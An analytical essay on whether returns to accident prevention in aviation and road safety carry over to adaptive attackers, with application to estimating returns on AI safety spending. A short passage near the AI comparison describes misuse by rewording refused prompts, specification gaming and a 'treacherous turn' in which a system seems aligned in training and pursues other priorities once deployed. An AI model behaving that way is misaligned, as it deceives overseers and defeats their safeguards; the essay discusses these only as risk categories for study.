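# Whether returns to accident prevention transfer to hazards from adaptive adversaries

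## What is a return to accident prevention, and which hazards adapt?

Airlines pay inspectors to look for fatigue cracks, which are fractures that grow slightly each time the metal bends and recovers. Governments pay screeners to look for hijackers' weapons. The return to protection is the amount of harm that extra inspection or screening prevents. Decades of flights and crash investigations make it possible to estimate this return for cracks, and for accidents generally. Announcing an inspection doesn't change how a crack grows, but a hijacker may read about the screening, watch it, and then pick another weapon or another airport.

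Whether an estimate from the first danger holds for the second matters outside aviation too. People who want to know how far spending on AI safety would lower the risk of a catastrophe have few figures of their own, so they look to industries with a long record of preventing accidents. Some of the harm they fear from AI would come from malfunctions, which resemble the crack, and some from people who deliberately use AI to do harm, who resemble the hijacker. AI systems might also pursue ends their developers did not intend, and researchers disagree about which of the two dangers that resembles.

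### Measuring the return

A dose-response curve, a term from pharmacology, relates the amount of protection someone buys to the harm that remains. Suppose that in a fleet of aircraft with no inspections, 80 cracks a decade would grow until a part failed. Suppose also that each inspection has an even chance of finding any given crack, including those that earlier inspections missed. One inspection per aircraft then leaves 40 failures a decade, two leave 20 and three leave 10. Each inspection costs the same, but the first prevents 40 failures and the third only 10.

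Real returns are usually smaller than this curve suggests. If inspectors miss a crack because it is behind a panel that nobody removes, they will miss it the next time too. Suppose 8 of the 80 cracks are in such places. Three inspections then leave 17 failures instead of 10, and no number of inspections gets the total below 8. So even for a hazard that does not adapt, one needs data on what protection achieved, because multiplying the success rates of separate checks can overstate their combined effect.

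The elasticity of risk compresses the curve into one number: the percentage fall in risk from one percent more spending on protection. For small changes,

ε = −(ΔR / R) / (Δs / s),

where R is the risk that remains and s is spending. If the elasticity is the same at every level of spending, the whole curve has the form R = R₀ × (s / s₀)^(−ε), with R₀ the risk at today's spending s₀.

Suppose a country spends $100 million a year on road barriers and 1,000 people a year still die in the crashes that barriers are meant to prevent. With an elasticity of 0.5, spending another $1 million a year saves about five lives a year. Doubling the budget reduces annual deaths to about 707, compared with about 933 if the elasticity is 0.1. Halving the deaths requires four times the budget with an elasticity of 0.5 and about a thousand times the budget with an elasticity of 0.1.

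An elasticity can also change along a single curve. In the fleet without hidden cracks, when every aircraft gets one inspection, one percent more money pays for a second inspection on one aircraft in a hundred, and failures fall by 0.5 percent. When every aircraft gets three, one percent more pays for a fourth inspection on three aircraft in a hundred, and failures fall by 1.5 percent. The elasticity has tripled although each extra inspection prevents fewer failures. Anyone who borrows an elasticity from another industry therefore needs to know how much protection that industry already had, even if the hazards are of the same kind.

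### Three ways a hazard can meet a defence

A fatigue crack is a stationary hazard, a source of harm whose behaviour does not change when people defend against it. Stationary hazards can still vary for other reasons. Old aircraft crack more than new ones, and storms vary with the seasons. Because stationary hazards do not adapt to defences, past results are a usable guide. Once an analyst has allowed for the age of the fleet and the number of flights, a method that found half the cracks last year should find about half of them next year.

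A hazard can adapt without intent through selection, in which whatever a defence fails to remove survives and spreads. Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic adapt this way. Imagine an infection of a billion bacteria in which one in ten million has a mutation that makes it resistant to the drug. The drug kills nearly all of them and leaves about 100. The patient's immune system often clears a remnant that small. If it does not, the survivors need only about 23 doublings to restore the original billion, and almost all of the new population is resistant. A second course of the same drug would cost as much as the first and achieve almost nothing.

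A hijacker is an adaptive adversary, an agent that observes or probes defences and chooses to change its target, method or effort in response. A bacterial population becomes resistant only after a drug has killed the susceptible bacteria, whereas a hijacker can change his plan after reading that an airport has bought a new scanner. He can also give up, so an adversary's response may raise or lower the return to protection.

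The difference matters a lot when defences are layered. If resistance to a second antibiotic is just as rare and arises independently, only one bacterium in 100 trillion resists both drugs, and the chance of finding even one such cell in the infection is about one in 100,000. This is why doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. Similarly, two checkpoints that each catch half of all weapons would let a quarter through if weapons arrived at random. But a person who discovers an object that neither checkpoint detects will bring that object, and even carefully measured catch rates don't predict his chances well.

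### Safety and security

Aviation and nuclear power have long had separate rules for accidents and deliberate attacks, treating the first as safety and the second as security. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes common standards for air travel as annexes to an international convention. ICAO's *Safety Management* (2013), which is Annex 19, defines safety as a state in which the risks of operating aircraft stay at or below an acceptable level. ICAO's *Annex 17* (2022) defines aviation security as safeguarding civil aviation against "acts of unlawful interference", which include hijacking, hostage-taking, destroying an aircraft in service and smuggling a weapon on board.

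Annex 19's definition of an accident leaves out injuries that other people inflict, so a passenger stabbed by a hijacker is not an accident victim. The clause on damage to the aircraft has no such exception and, read literally, would count an airliner torn open by a bomb. An analyst who wants accident statistics that cover only stationary hazards therefore has to check how the compilers handled such cases.

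The two annexes also prescribe different practices. ICAO wants security measures to vary in timing, place and method, because unpredictability makes them a stronger deterrent. Inspecting for cracks at irregular intervals would only give some cracks longer to grow. States must keep the threat to aviation under constant review and adjust their programmes to it. They must also run security tests, sometimes in secret, that simulate an attempt at an unlawful act. In these red-team tests, people hired by the defender play the attacker. An inspector's skill at finding cracks in a sample probably carries over to cracks in service, but how well a mock hijacker represents a real one depends on how inventive the tester is.

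The two fields differ most in how they treat secrecy. In the safety annex, ICAO recommends the "free exchange of information on actual and potential safety deficiencies", and ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) announces stronger provisions on sharing from November 2026. The security annex requires states to protect sensitive information, and ICAO restricts access to the accompanying manual. States must share threat information with one another, but under rules against disclosure. The rules differ because attackers can also use a bulletin about a scanner's blind spot, whereas a bulletin about a weak wing joint helps mechanics without affecting the joint.

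ICAO adopted the security annex in 1974 and had amended it 18 times by 2022. Safety rules change too, so the number of amendments proves little. But ICAO described the 1989 revision as a reply to "new situations which arose from grave acts of unlawful interference", a reason that could not apply to a rule about metal fatigue.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines nuclear safety as proper operation, the prevention of accidents and the mitigation of their consequences. It defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or intentional unauthorized acts. The agency acknowledges that there is "not an exact distinction" between the two. Safety covers harm from radiation whatever the cause, so it overlaps with security, and a single measure, such as controlling who enters a plant, can serve both.

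The IAEA is firmer about estimating risk. Under one of its definitions, risk is the probability of each possible sequence of events multiplied by a measure of its consequences, summed over all the sequences. In safety work, those probabilities often come from the observed or modelled frequencies of random events. In security, the IAEA says, likelihoods are "very unlikely to be quantifiable" because they usually depend on what people decide. That is a strong claim, since many insurers price the risk of theft, which also depends on people's decisions. But it shows that the nuclear industry's own standard-setters doubt whether their best-known way of measuring safety applies to sabotage.

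Both bodies classify hazards by intention, but the return to protection depends on whether the hazard responds to it. Bacteria respond without intending anything. A technician who wedges open a security door because its alarm annoys him means no harm, but he is reacting to the defence and weakening it. A man who attacks a pilot in a drunken rage does intend harm, but he has not studied the defences, so for the airline he is close to a random event.

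### The comparison with AI

Economists such as Charles Jones who ask how much a society should spend on AI safety need an estimate of what the spending achieves, but AI has no record that supplies one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, including car crashes and privacy leaks. However, a count of incidents cannot show how harm varies with the amount of protection unless someone also knows how much protection was in place each time. Existential catastrophes cannot provide the usual kind of record because, as Grey and Segerie point out, nobody could learn from one and build better safeguards afterwards.

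*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many concern arms races and treaties, but a newer group looks at how governments regulate nuclear power, often alongside aviation, medicines and finance. Hatz reports that Wasil, Clymer and colleagues want AI developers to demonstrate that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance, a principle from nuclear regulation. Judge and colleagues use the American nuclear and aviation regulators as models for a single outside body with deep technical expertise. Ortega proposes the kind of incident reporting that both industries use, and Trout examines nuclear liability law, which often channels claims to the plant's operator, caps them and requires insurance.

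Hatz finds this group of writers quite optimistic about adapting proven frameworks, but some of the frameworks fit one kind of hazard better than another. A developer can show that a risk lies below a threshold if it can calculate the probability, but the IAEA doubts that anyone can calculate it for a deliberate attack. Open incident reports help engineers fix faults, but a detailed report of how someone talked a model into helping with a crime may also help others do the same.

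Hatz collects objections to the nuclear analogy, mostly that AI is software and hard to monitor, that private firms lead its development, that it moves fast, and that governments disagree about how dangerous it is. The list does not include whether the hazard responds to the defence. Manheim and colleagues come close to this question when they ask risk managers to allow for new opportunities for misuse. Stafford and colleagues model a response by the developers themselves, who in a race may treat better safety as a reason to deploy immature systems sooner, so that investment in safety raises the risk.

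Hatz argues that the analogy can supply concepts, warnings and bold ideas even if the two technologies are not much alike. That seems right, but it does little to justify borrowing a number, because an elasticity from aviation is useful for AI only if protection works on the two hazards in a similar way.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) make a broader case for continuity. They review 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and present AI safety as a natural extension of older technological safety. They compare work on accurate and robust models to reliability engineering, and work on keeping AI agents within limits to control theory. Of the eight types of risk they identify, the most frequent is noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that throw a model off. Noise in a photograph, like a crack, is a stationary hazard. Adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately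 alters an input to fool the model, rank third from the bottom, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare these to cybersecurity instead. Their search ended in November 2023 and covered few of the papers that AI companies publish themselves, so the ranking is weak evidence about the balance of research today. Even so, they connect AI safety to both technological safety and cybersecurity, and only the first deals mainly with stationary hazards.

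Writers on AI risk commonly divide it into accidents, misuse and misalignment, though the categories vary by author. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause, and misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Grey and Segerie keep misuse and misalignment, add systemic risks such as mass unemployment, and treat accidents as something that worsens every other risk rather than a separate category. They also report that many of the more than 1,600 AI risks in one catalogue fit no single category.

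These categories sort risks by who or what is responsible, much as the aviation and nuclear bodies sort by intention, so they only partly settle whether a hazard responds to prevention. Noisy data that causes an accident does not respond. Someone misusing a model can, by trying another wording or another model when the first refuses. Misalignment is harder to place because Grey and Segerie include two different problems under it. One is specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions in a way nobody wanted. The other is the treacherous turn, in which a system appears aligned during training and reveals other priorities once it is in use. Specification gaming could be an ordinary design fault, or it could be the product of selection if training removes the faults that developers notice and leaves the rest. A treacherous turn would be a response the system chose.

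## How did air and road accidents respond to safety effort?

### Metal fatigue after the Comet

On 10 January 1954 a de Havilland Comet broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The Comet was the world's first jet airliner and had been in service for less than two years. BOAC, the British airline that flew it, grounded its Comets, and the manufacturer made dozens of changes aimed at possible causes such as an engine fire. Flights resumed in March. On 8 April a second Comet broke up south of Naples and killed 21 people.

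Government engineers at Farnborough in England then put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water. They pumped more water into the cabin and let it out, so that each cycle imitated the pressure changes of one flight. They used water because compressed air would have burst the cabin like a bomb and destroyed the evidence. The fuselage had already made about 1,200 flights, and after about 1,800 more simulated flights in the tank it split open from the corner of a cut-out in the cabin wall. Salvage crews raised much of the Elba aircraft from the sea, and investigators found signs of fatigue at the corner of an opening in its roof.

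Every pressurised cabin stretches a little on each flight, so the same cause would have kept destroying Comets until someone removed it. Because engineers could reproduce the crack in a tank, they could test a new design on the ground instead of waiting for another crash. Later Comets had thicker skin and rounder windows. Strengthening one part of a structure can shift load to another, but engineers can calculate where the load will go and test that part too. The money spent on the investigation therefore protected passengers for decades.

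Laboratory tests can still mislead. Before the crashes, de Havilland tested a section of Comet cabin through about 18,000 pressure cycles, roughly six times as many as the fuselage that investigators later tested in a tank survived. But the company had first tested the same section at a much higher pressure, which made the metal around the openings more resistant to fatigue than in the aircraft that carried passengers. Once investigators understood the mistake, manufacturers could avoid it in later tests.

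Rules written after the Comet let manufacturers rely on backup structure to carry the load if one part broke. In 1977 the tail of a Boeing 707 freighter failed near Lusaka in Zambia, killing all six people on board. The tail had backup structure, but fatigue had broken the main part and inspectors had not noticed. The following year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, began to require damage tolerance in new designs, which means that a manufacturer must assume the structure contains cracks and show that inspectors will find them before they become dangerous.

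The calculation uses a relation that engineers established in the laboratory in the early 1960s:

da/dN = C × (ΔK)^m

Here a is the length of the crack and N is the number of load cycles, which for a cabin is the number of flights. ΔK is the range of stress intensity at the crack's tip during each cycle. It rises with the load and with the square root of the crack's length, so long cracks grow faster than short ones. C and m are constants that engineers measure for each alloy.

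Suppose inspectors can detect a crack once it reaches 5 millimetres, and it takes another 12,000 flights to grow to a dangerous 50. An inspection every 4,000 flights gives them three chances to find it. If each inspection finds nine in ten such cracks and the misses are independent, one crack in a thousand gets through. Inspecting twice as often would cut that to one in a million under the same assumptions, but more would get through if some cracks were in places inspectors can't see, because every inspection would miss them. The inspection schedule doesn't affect how cracks grow, so an interval that was right before the airline adopted it is still right afterwards.

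Aloha Airlines Flight 243 exposed a weakness in how the industry applied this approach. On 28 April 1988, about 18 feet of cabin roof tore off a Boeing 737 over Hawaii. The rush of air swept a flight attendant to her death, and the pilots landed with everyone else alive. The aircraft was 19 years old and had made 89,680 flights, mostly short hops between islands. The glue between overlapping skin panels had failed, so the rivets carried load that the designers had meant the glue to share. Small cracks grew from many neighbouring rivet holes and joined up. An analysis that assumes a single crack growing through sound metal overestimates the time before failure if the metal ahead is also cracked.

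The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing the damage and criticised the FAA's oversight. The FAA ordered work on the joints of other old 737s. In 1998 it began to require full-scale fatigue tests to show that a new design would not develop widespread cracking within its planned life. In 2010 it told manufacturers to set a limit, in flights or hours, on how long the test evidence holds for each type of aircraft. The cracks had surprised people because the fleet had aged, and the new tests and limits dealt with ageing directly.

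Maintenance can cause fatigue cracks. In 1968 a wing broke off a Vickers Viscount in Western Australia because of fatigue that began with a maintenance error, and all 26 people on board died. Such errors lower the return to maintenance, but a successful investigation does not make later ones more common.

### The airline record

A history of one kind of failure cannot give the return to safety spending as a whole. For that, analysts often turn to the overall death rate. Arnold Barnett, who studies airline safety at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra extended a long series to 2022 in a paper they published in 2024. They divide passengers killed by passengers carried, which gives the chance that the holder of a randomly chosen boarding pass dies on the journey. These are the worldwide figures from MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, with the change from each period to the next:

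| Period | Death risk per boarding | Fall from previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | – |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 53% |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 42% |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 52% |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 66% |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 42% |

The risk fell by a factor of 39, or about 7 percent a year. The last fall looks small partly because it covers a shorter period. Its annual rate was also about 7 percent, slower than the roughly 10 percent of the previous fall. Barnett (2019), in *Airline Safety*, prefers to measure risk per boarding because risk per flight overstated the danger to a typical passenger. In 2008–2017, aircraft that suffered fatalities carried 62 passengers on average, compared with 102 on all scheduled flights.

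The series includes deliberate acts. Gallagher's *Steady Improvement* (2024), a reprint of a Flight Safety Foundation article, quotes the paper's statement that risk from "accidents and deliberate acts" fell by 7 percent a year. The total therefore combines hijackings and bombings with fatigue and pilot error, so the trend does not measure stationary hazards alone.

One event can greatly change the split between accidental and deliberate deaths. In the two safer of Barnett and Reig Torra's three groups of countries, 153 passengers died from 2018 to 2022, 123 of them on a China Eastern flight that crashed in 2022. MIT News calls the crash an accident, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported that year that American officials thought someone in the cockpit had put the aircraft into a dive on purpose. If they were right, one deliberate act caused four-fifths of those deaths.

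Annual totals are even more sensitive to single crashes. Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020) gives 12 deaths for 2017 and 473 for 2018. ICAO counted 85 accidents on scheduled flights in 2025, down from 95 in 2024, and four fatal accidents, down from ten. But deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. ICAO's death rate for 2025 was 78 per billion passengers, or about one in 13 million, which is close to the latest figure in the table, although ICAO's death total appears to include people on the ground.

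IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 2025, eight of them fatal, with 394 deaths on board. IATA covers some unscheduled flights that ICAO leaves out, but it ignores aircraft damage below a certain cost. Airbus, in *Traffic and Accidents in 2025*, counted only three fatal accidents. A trend that combines figures from different organisations may therefore reflect a change of definition instead of a change in safety. ICAO and IATA report by calendar year, so neither has a full-year total for 2026 yet.

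The trend also depends on which accidents are counted. IATA puts the rate of all accidents at 1.32 per million flights in 2025, close to its ten-year average of 1.31. Over roughly the same decade, fatal accidents fell from one in 3.5 million flights to one in 5.6 million. Inflation may explain part of the difference. Since 2005, IATA has kept its damage threshold at $1 million or a tenth of the aircraft's value, whichever is lower, so lighter damage now qualifies as an accident.

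### Why the trend is not a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve needs a dose, and the airline series has no matching record of what manufacturers, airlines and governments spent on safety. Even if it did, other things changed at the same time. For small changes,

annual fall in risk ≈ ε × annual growth in safety spending + annual fall from everything else,

where ε is the elasticity of risk. Suppose safety spending grew by 4 percent a year while risk fell by 7 percent. If spending caused the whole fall, the elasticity is 1.75. If better technology and growing experience would have cut the risk by 5 percent a year anyway, spending caused only the other 2 percent and the elasticity is 0.5. Halving the remaining risk would take about one and a half times the budget in the first case and four times in the second. The trend is equally consistent with both.

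The effects of safety spending are hard to separate from those of new technology. Airlines bought jet engines for speed and economy, but these also failed less often than the piston engines they replaced. Barnett suggested to MIT News that collision-avoidance systems, training and the work of regulators and investigators all contributed. But he and Reig Torra set out mainly to measure the trend, and he told Insurance Journal that an earlier paper in the series did not explain its causes either.

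Experience has a separate effect on safety. After the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, new carriers entered the market. *Airline Safety: The Last Decade* reports that their combined death risk per flight in 1979–86 was twelve times that of the established airlines. Most of the new carriers had no fatal crashes, so a few accidents account for the gap, but it was statistically significant. Old and new carriers had the same national regulator, so regulatory effort alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

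Past success also changes what later effort can achieve. Searle (2026), IATA's director of safety, writes in *The Safety Paradox* that accident reports were among the biggest sources of early improvement. Airlines had one accident for every 269,000 flights in 2005 and one for every 760,000 in 2025, so investigators now have fewer accidents to learn from. An elasticity estimated when crashes were common may therefore be wrong today, even for aviation.

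Comparing airlines with one another doesn't solve the problem. In 2025, airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, and other airlines had 2.55. But airlines that can pass the audit probably had better maintenance and training to begin with, and many of the others fly in places with poorer airports and weaker oversight, so the audit probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

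### Measuring one road-safety measure at a time

Roads make the measurement easier because crashes are common and highway agencies install the same device in hundreds of places at different times. Engineers express the result as a crash modification factor (CMF):

CMF = expected crashes with the measure / expected crashes without it.

A crash modification factor (CMF) of 0.8 means the measure prevents a fifth of the crashes, and a CMF above 1 means it causes more crashes than it prevents.

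One example is the rumble strip, a line of grooves in the road surface that makes a car shake and roar when it drifts out of its lane, alerting a sleepy or distracted driver. In *Guidance for the Design and Application of Shoulder and Centerline Rumble Strips*, Torbic and colleagues (2009) estimated that centre-line strips on rural two-lane roads in the United States reduced injury-causing head-on crashes and sideswipes between oncoming vehicles by 44 percent (a CMF of 0.56). The estimated reduction for all injury crashes was only 12 percent (a CMF of 0.88), because the strips do little to prevent collisions at junctions or with deer.

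The denominator has to be estimated, since nobody can observe how many crashes a road would have had without the strips. Agencies often treat a road after a few bad years, some of which were bad luck that would have ended anyway. Suppose a road had 12 crashes in three years and similar roads averaged 8. If 7 crashes follow in the three years after treatment, a simple before-and-after comparison gives a CMF of 0.58. Researchers correct for luck by taking a weighted average of the road's own record and that of similar roads. With equal weights, they would expect 10 crashes without treatment, which gives a CMF of 0.70.

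One can build a dose-response curve from such estimates. For example, three groups of road, each 100 miles long, might have 40, 20 and 10 injury crashes a year between oncoming vehicles. If the CMF is 0.56 everywhere, strips would prevent about 18 crashes a year on the first group, 9 on the second and 4 on the third, at the same cost for each group. Unlike the airline trend, this curve is based on an estimate of the measure's own effect.

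Researchers calculate a CMF from crashes among ordinary drivers, so unlike a laboratory test, it includes any change in how people drive once they notice the strips.

### Do drivers take the safety back?

Unlike fatigue cracks, drivers can respond to protection. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that they respond a great deal. The United States had recently required seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and other devices in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without them. Peltzman objected that these studies assumed drivers would not change their behaviour. Driving fast saves time but increases risk, so if a device makes crashes more survivable, a sensible driver may choose to go faster.

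It helps to write the response as an offset, b, which is the share of the benefit that drivers give up:

actual reduction in harm = (1 − b) × reduction if nobody changed behaviour.

An offset of zero means that drivers don't change how they drive in response to the device. At one, their riskier driving cancels the benefit, and above one the device does net harm. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from before the regulations and used it to predict later death rates without them. Actual rates were about as high as predicted, so he concluded that the offset was close to one. His figures over time also suggested that fewer people in cars died but more pedestrians did, as one would expect if protected drivers took more risks.

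Peltzman's argument depends mostly on his forecast, because a modest error in it could hide a 20 percent benefit. Leon Robertson criticised Peltzman's choice of data and variables in 1977. John Graham and Steven Garber showed in 1984 that Peltzman's conclusion depended on the model's mathematical form, and that a plausible alternative implied the regulations had saved many lives.

A study of Munich taxis in the 1980s supported Peltzman's idea with more direct evidence than his own, because the researchers observed drivers' behaviour as well as their accidents. Aschenbrenner and Biehl compared taxis from one company that had anti-lock brakes with otherwise similar taxis that did not. These brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can steer while braking hard. Over about three years, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents. Observers rode as passengers without telling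 the drivers why, and found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. But the evidence comes from professional drivers at one firm, who could earn more by hurrying.

Charles Kahane and Jennifer Dang (2009) studied anti-lock brakes across the American car fleet for the government's road-safety agency. They found almost no net effect on fatal crashes, because a fall in pedestrian deaths balanced a rise in deaths in cars that ran off the road. However, the brakes reduced cars' involvement in crashes of all kinds by about 6 percent, so the offset was incomplete for ordinary crashes. The cause of the offset in fatal crashes isn't clear. Drivers may have gone faster, or they may have swerved off the road because the brakes let them steer during an emergency stop.

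There is less evidence that drivers compensate for seat belts. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) used the different dates on which American states passed seat-belt laws to separate the laws' effect from the national trend. They found that greater belt use reduced deaths, though by much less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. But Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering (2006) followed individual drivers in Washington State and concluded that people who acquired airbags and anti-lock brakes offset the safety gains by driving more aggressively.

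James Hedlund's review *Risky Business* (2000) helps explain the disagreement. Drivers are more likely to compensate for a safety measure if they notice it, if it changes how driving feels, if they have something to gain from driving differently, and if they are free to do so. Better brakes meet all of these conditions, especially for a taxi driver. A collapsible steering column meets hardly any, because a driver never feels it until he crashes. The evidence is consistent with compensation that offsets some of the safety gain but usually not all of it, by an amount that varies by device. If the offset is a quarter, an elasticity of 0.5 falls to about 0.38. An elasticity measured on real roads already includes this loss.

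A driver who relaxes is still very different from an opponent. He wants to arrive sooner or pay less attention, and a crash defeats his purpose, so he stops taking extra risks when they begin to worry him. If an agency puts rumble strips on half its roads, drowsy drivers don't choose the other half in order to hit an oncoming car. Researchers can average the responses of millions of drivers, and next year's average will probably be similar. An opponent wants the harm itself, or something he can get only by causing it. He loses nothing when a defence fails, and one person who finds a gap can tell others where it is.

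Drivers do look for ways around safety measures that target something they want to do. Many brake for a speed camera and accelerate after it, and some drunk drivers use phone apps to avoid police checkpoints. Counting crashes only beside the camera would overstate its benefit, because some of the speeding has moved down the road.

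## What happens to the return when the hazard can choose?

An attacker has a much stronger reason to study defences than a driver who slows down only for speed cameras, because the attacker wants to hurt people. He may switch to a less protected target or method (displacement), put more effort into attacking the same target, or decide that no attack is worth attempting (deterrence). Displacement and extra effort lower the return to protection, and deterrence raises it.

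### Displacement

In an invented example with arbitrary units, a railway has two routes. A route with x units of protection loses 10·exp(−x) a year to accidents, so each further unit removes about 63 percent of the remaining loss. If the railway instead faces an attacker, he strikes once a year, can see how well each route is protected, and inflicts a loss of 20·exp(−x) on the weaker one. Without protection, the railway loses 20 a year to either hazard.

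| Protection on each route | Accident losses | Attack losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 and 0 | 13.7 | 20 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 12.1 | 12.1 |

One unit spent on one route cuts accident losses to 13.7 but does not reduce attack losses, because the attacker uses the other route. If he chose a route by coin toss, his expected damage would also fall to 13.7. Because he chooses the unprotected route instead, the whole gain is lost, so the offset b is 1 in the formula for drivers who take back part of a safety gain. A manager who looked only at the protected route would see attacks there stop and might conclude that the protection had worked perfectly.

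If the railway puts half a unit of protection on each route, the attacker has no weaker route to choose, and attack losses fall to 12.1, the same as accident losses. As long as both routes are protected equally, losses from the two hazards are the same at every level of protection. Displacement therefore lowers the return to protecting only some targets, but not the return to protecting all of them evenly.

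Protecting everything evenly gets expensive when there are many targets. Suppose the railway has ten routes, and accidents cost 11 a year on one old route and 1 on each of the others. Spending one unit on the old route cuts the total from 20 to about 13. An attacker who can inflict 20 on any of the ten would avoid the old route, and spreading the same unit over all ten would cut his damage only to 18.1. With accidents, a defender can look for the few places where most of the harm occurs, but there are no such places when an attacker can do equal damage anywhere.

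Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, reach a similar conclusion using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In one of their numerical examples, a defender with a single target does best to spend 1 unit guarding it against terrorists and nothing protecting it from natural disasters. When they add a second target that the terrorist values 30 times as much, he puts all his effort into that one. The defender stops guarding the first target against terrorists, spends 0.4 units protecting it from natural disasters, and spends 0.5 guarding the second. Zhuang and Bier suggest that the United States Department of Homeland Security may have overemphasized terrorism relative to natural disasters, though they exempt measures such as intelligence and border security, which protect many targets at once.

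Displacement also requires the attacker's resources to be limited. Zhuang and Bier show that if he is neutral about risk and each extra unit of effort is equally burdensome, however much he has already exerted, he decides how hard to attack each target separately. Protecting one target doesn't send him to another, because he was already attacking the other as hard as he thought worthwhile.

The railway example makes the extreme assumption that the attacker loses nothing by switching. Suppose instead that he could do only 12 units of damage on the second route because it is further from his base. Spending about half a unit on protecting the first route then cuts his damage from 20 to 12, and any more spent on that route alone is wasted. Berrebi and Lakdawalla (2007), in *How Does Terrorism Risk Vary Across Space and Time?*, found that such differences matter to real attackers. In Israel from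 1949 to 2004, terrorists more often struck places near their own bases and international borders, and places close to symbolic centres of government. This is evidence that terrorists weigh costs and benefits, but distance from a border is not a defence, and the study did not vary it experimentally.

When targets have different owners, displacement also makes an owner's return on protection differ from everyone else's. Suppose the two routes belong to two companies and the attacker, while both are unprotected, picks either with equal probability. Each company expects to lose 10. If one buys protection, its expected loss drops to zero and its neighbour's doubles, so the buyer benefits but the country's total expected loss is still 20. The neighbour now has a strong incentive to buy slightly more protection than the first company did. Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), in *The Interdependence Between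 Homeland Security Efforts of a State and a Terrorist's Choice of Attack*, describe earlier research in which countries that protect themselves independently spend too much for this reason. They also cite laboratory experiments in which participants acting as defenders overspent in the same way. A single government responsible for both targets would count the neighbour's loss too.

### Deterrence

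An attacker spends money and time on an attack, and may lose his freedom or his life. Suppose the railway's attacker gives up once he expects to do less than 8 units of damage. If both routes are equally protected, the damage he expects to do falls to 8 units when each route has 0.92 units of protection, and attacks stop. Accidents at that level of protection would still do 8 units of damage.

Protection has removed 20 units of expected harm but would have removed only 12 if the attacker had kept trying, so the offset is negative, about −0.67. Expected harm also falls abruptly when the attacker gives up. At 0.90 units of protection per route, the attacker still expects to do 8.1 units of damage and still attacks. At 0.92 the attacks stop, so the last few hundredths of a unit prevent more harm than the entire first half-unit. An analyst whose data stopped at 0.90 would conclude that attacks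 respond to protection just as accidents do. An analyst who compared no protection with 0.92 units would find a much higher return, but would be wrong to expect the same from further spending, because there would be no attacks left to prevent.

With many possible attackers, losses may fall gradually as spending rises, instead of dropping suddenly. Suppose each attacker is responsible for a small share of the 20 units, and the levels of damage below which they give up are spread evenly between 0 and 20. If protecting each route equally halves the damage an attack can do, half the attackers also quit, and total harm falls to a quarter. Losses are then 20·exp(−2x), and the elasticity of risk is twice as high as for accidents at every level of spending, so an elasticity taken from accidents would be too low for these attackers. Spending half a unit on each route leaves 7.4 units of attack losses,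 compared with 12.1 for accidents.

Whether terrorists respond in this way is disputed. The 2002 US National Security Strategy argued that traditional deterrence would not work against them. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005/06) identifies the claim that terrorists are irrational as a key argument against any deterrence strategy, although it says the claim is more common in the popular press. However, protection deters by making an attack likely to fail, rather than by threatening punishment. Someone willing to die in an attack has little to fear from prison, but may still care whether the attack succeeds.

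Protection can also attract attackers. Mathews and Lowenberg point out that some terrorists may want the prestige of hitting a heavily guarded site. The models of displacement and deterrence in this literature mostly assume that a target becomes less attractive as its protection improves.

### Attackers who try harder

The railway's attacker chose where to strike and whether to strike, but not how hard. To see what effort does to the return, take a second invented example with only one target. The attacker spends effort a, the defender has spent d on protection, and the attack succeeds with probability a/(a+d). Success is worth 100 to the attacker and his effort costs him a, so he chooses a to maximise

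100 × a/(a+d) − a.

He should add effort until one more unit raises his expected prize by exactly one, which happens when 100d/(a+d)² = 1. Solving for a gives his best effort, and putting that back into the probability gives his chance of success:

a = √(100d) − d, success = 1 − √(d/100).

Both formulas hold up to d = 100, where effort reaches zero.

Suppose an analyst observes that the attacker spends 9 when d = 1, and predicts the effect of more protection by assuming the attacker will still spend 9.

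| Defence d | Attacker's best effort | Actual chance of success | Predicted chance with effort fixed at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 69% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 26% |
| 81 | 9 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 8% |

Between d = 1 and d = 81, the analyst overestimates how well protection works. At d = 25, the attacker succeeds half the time, about twice as often as the analyst expected. Above d = 81, the analyst underestimates protection, predicting an 8 percent chance of success at a level where the attacker has given up.

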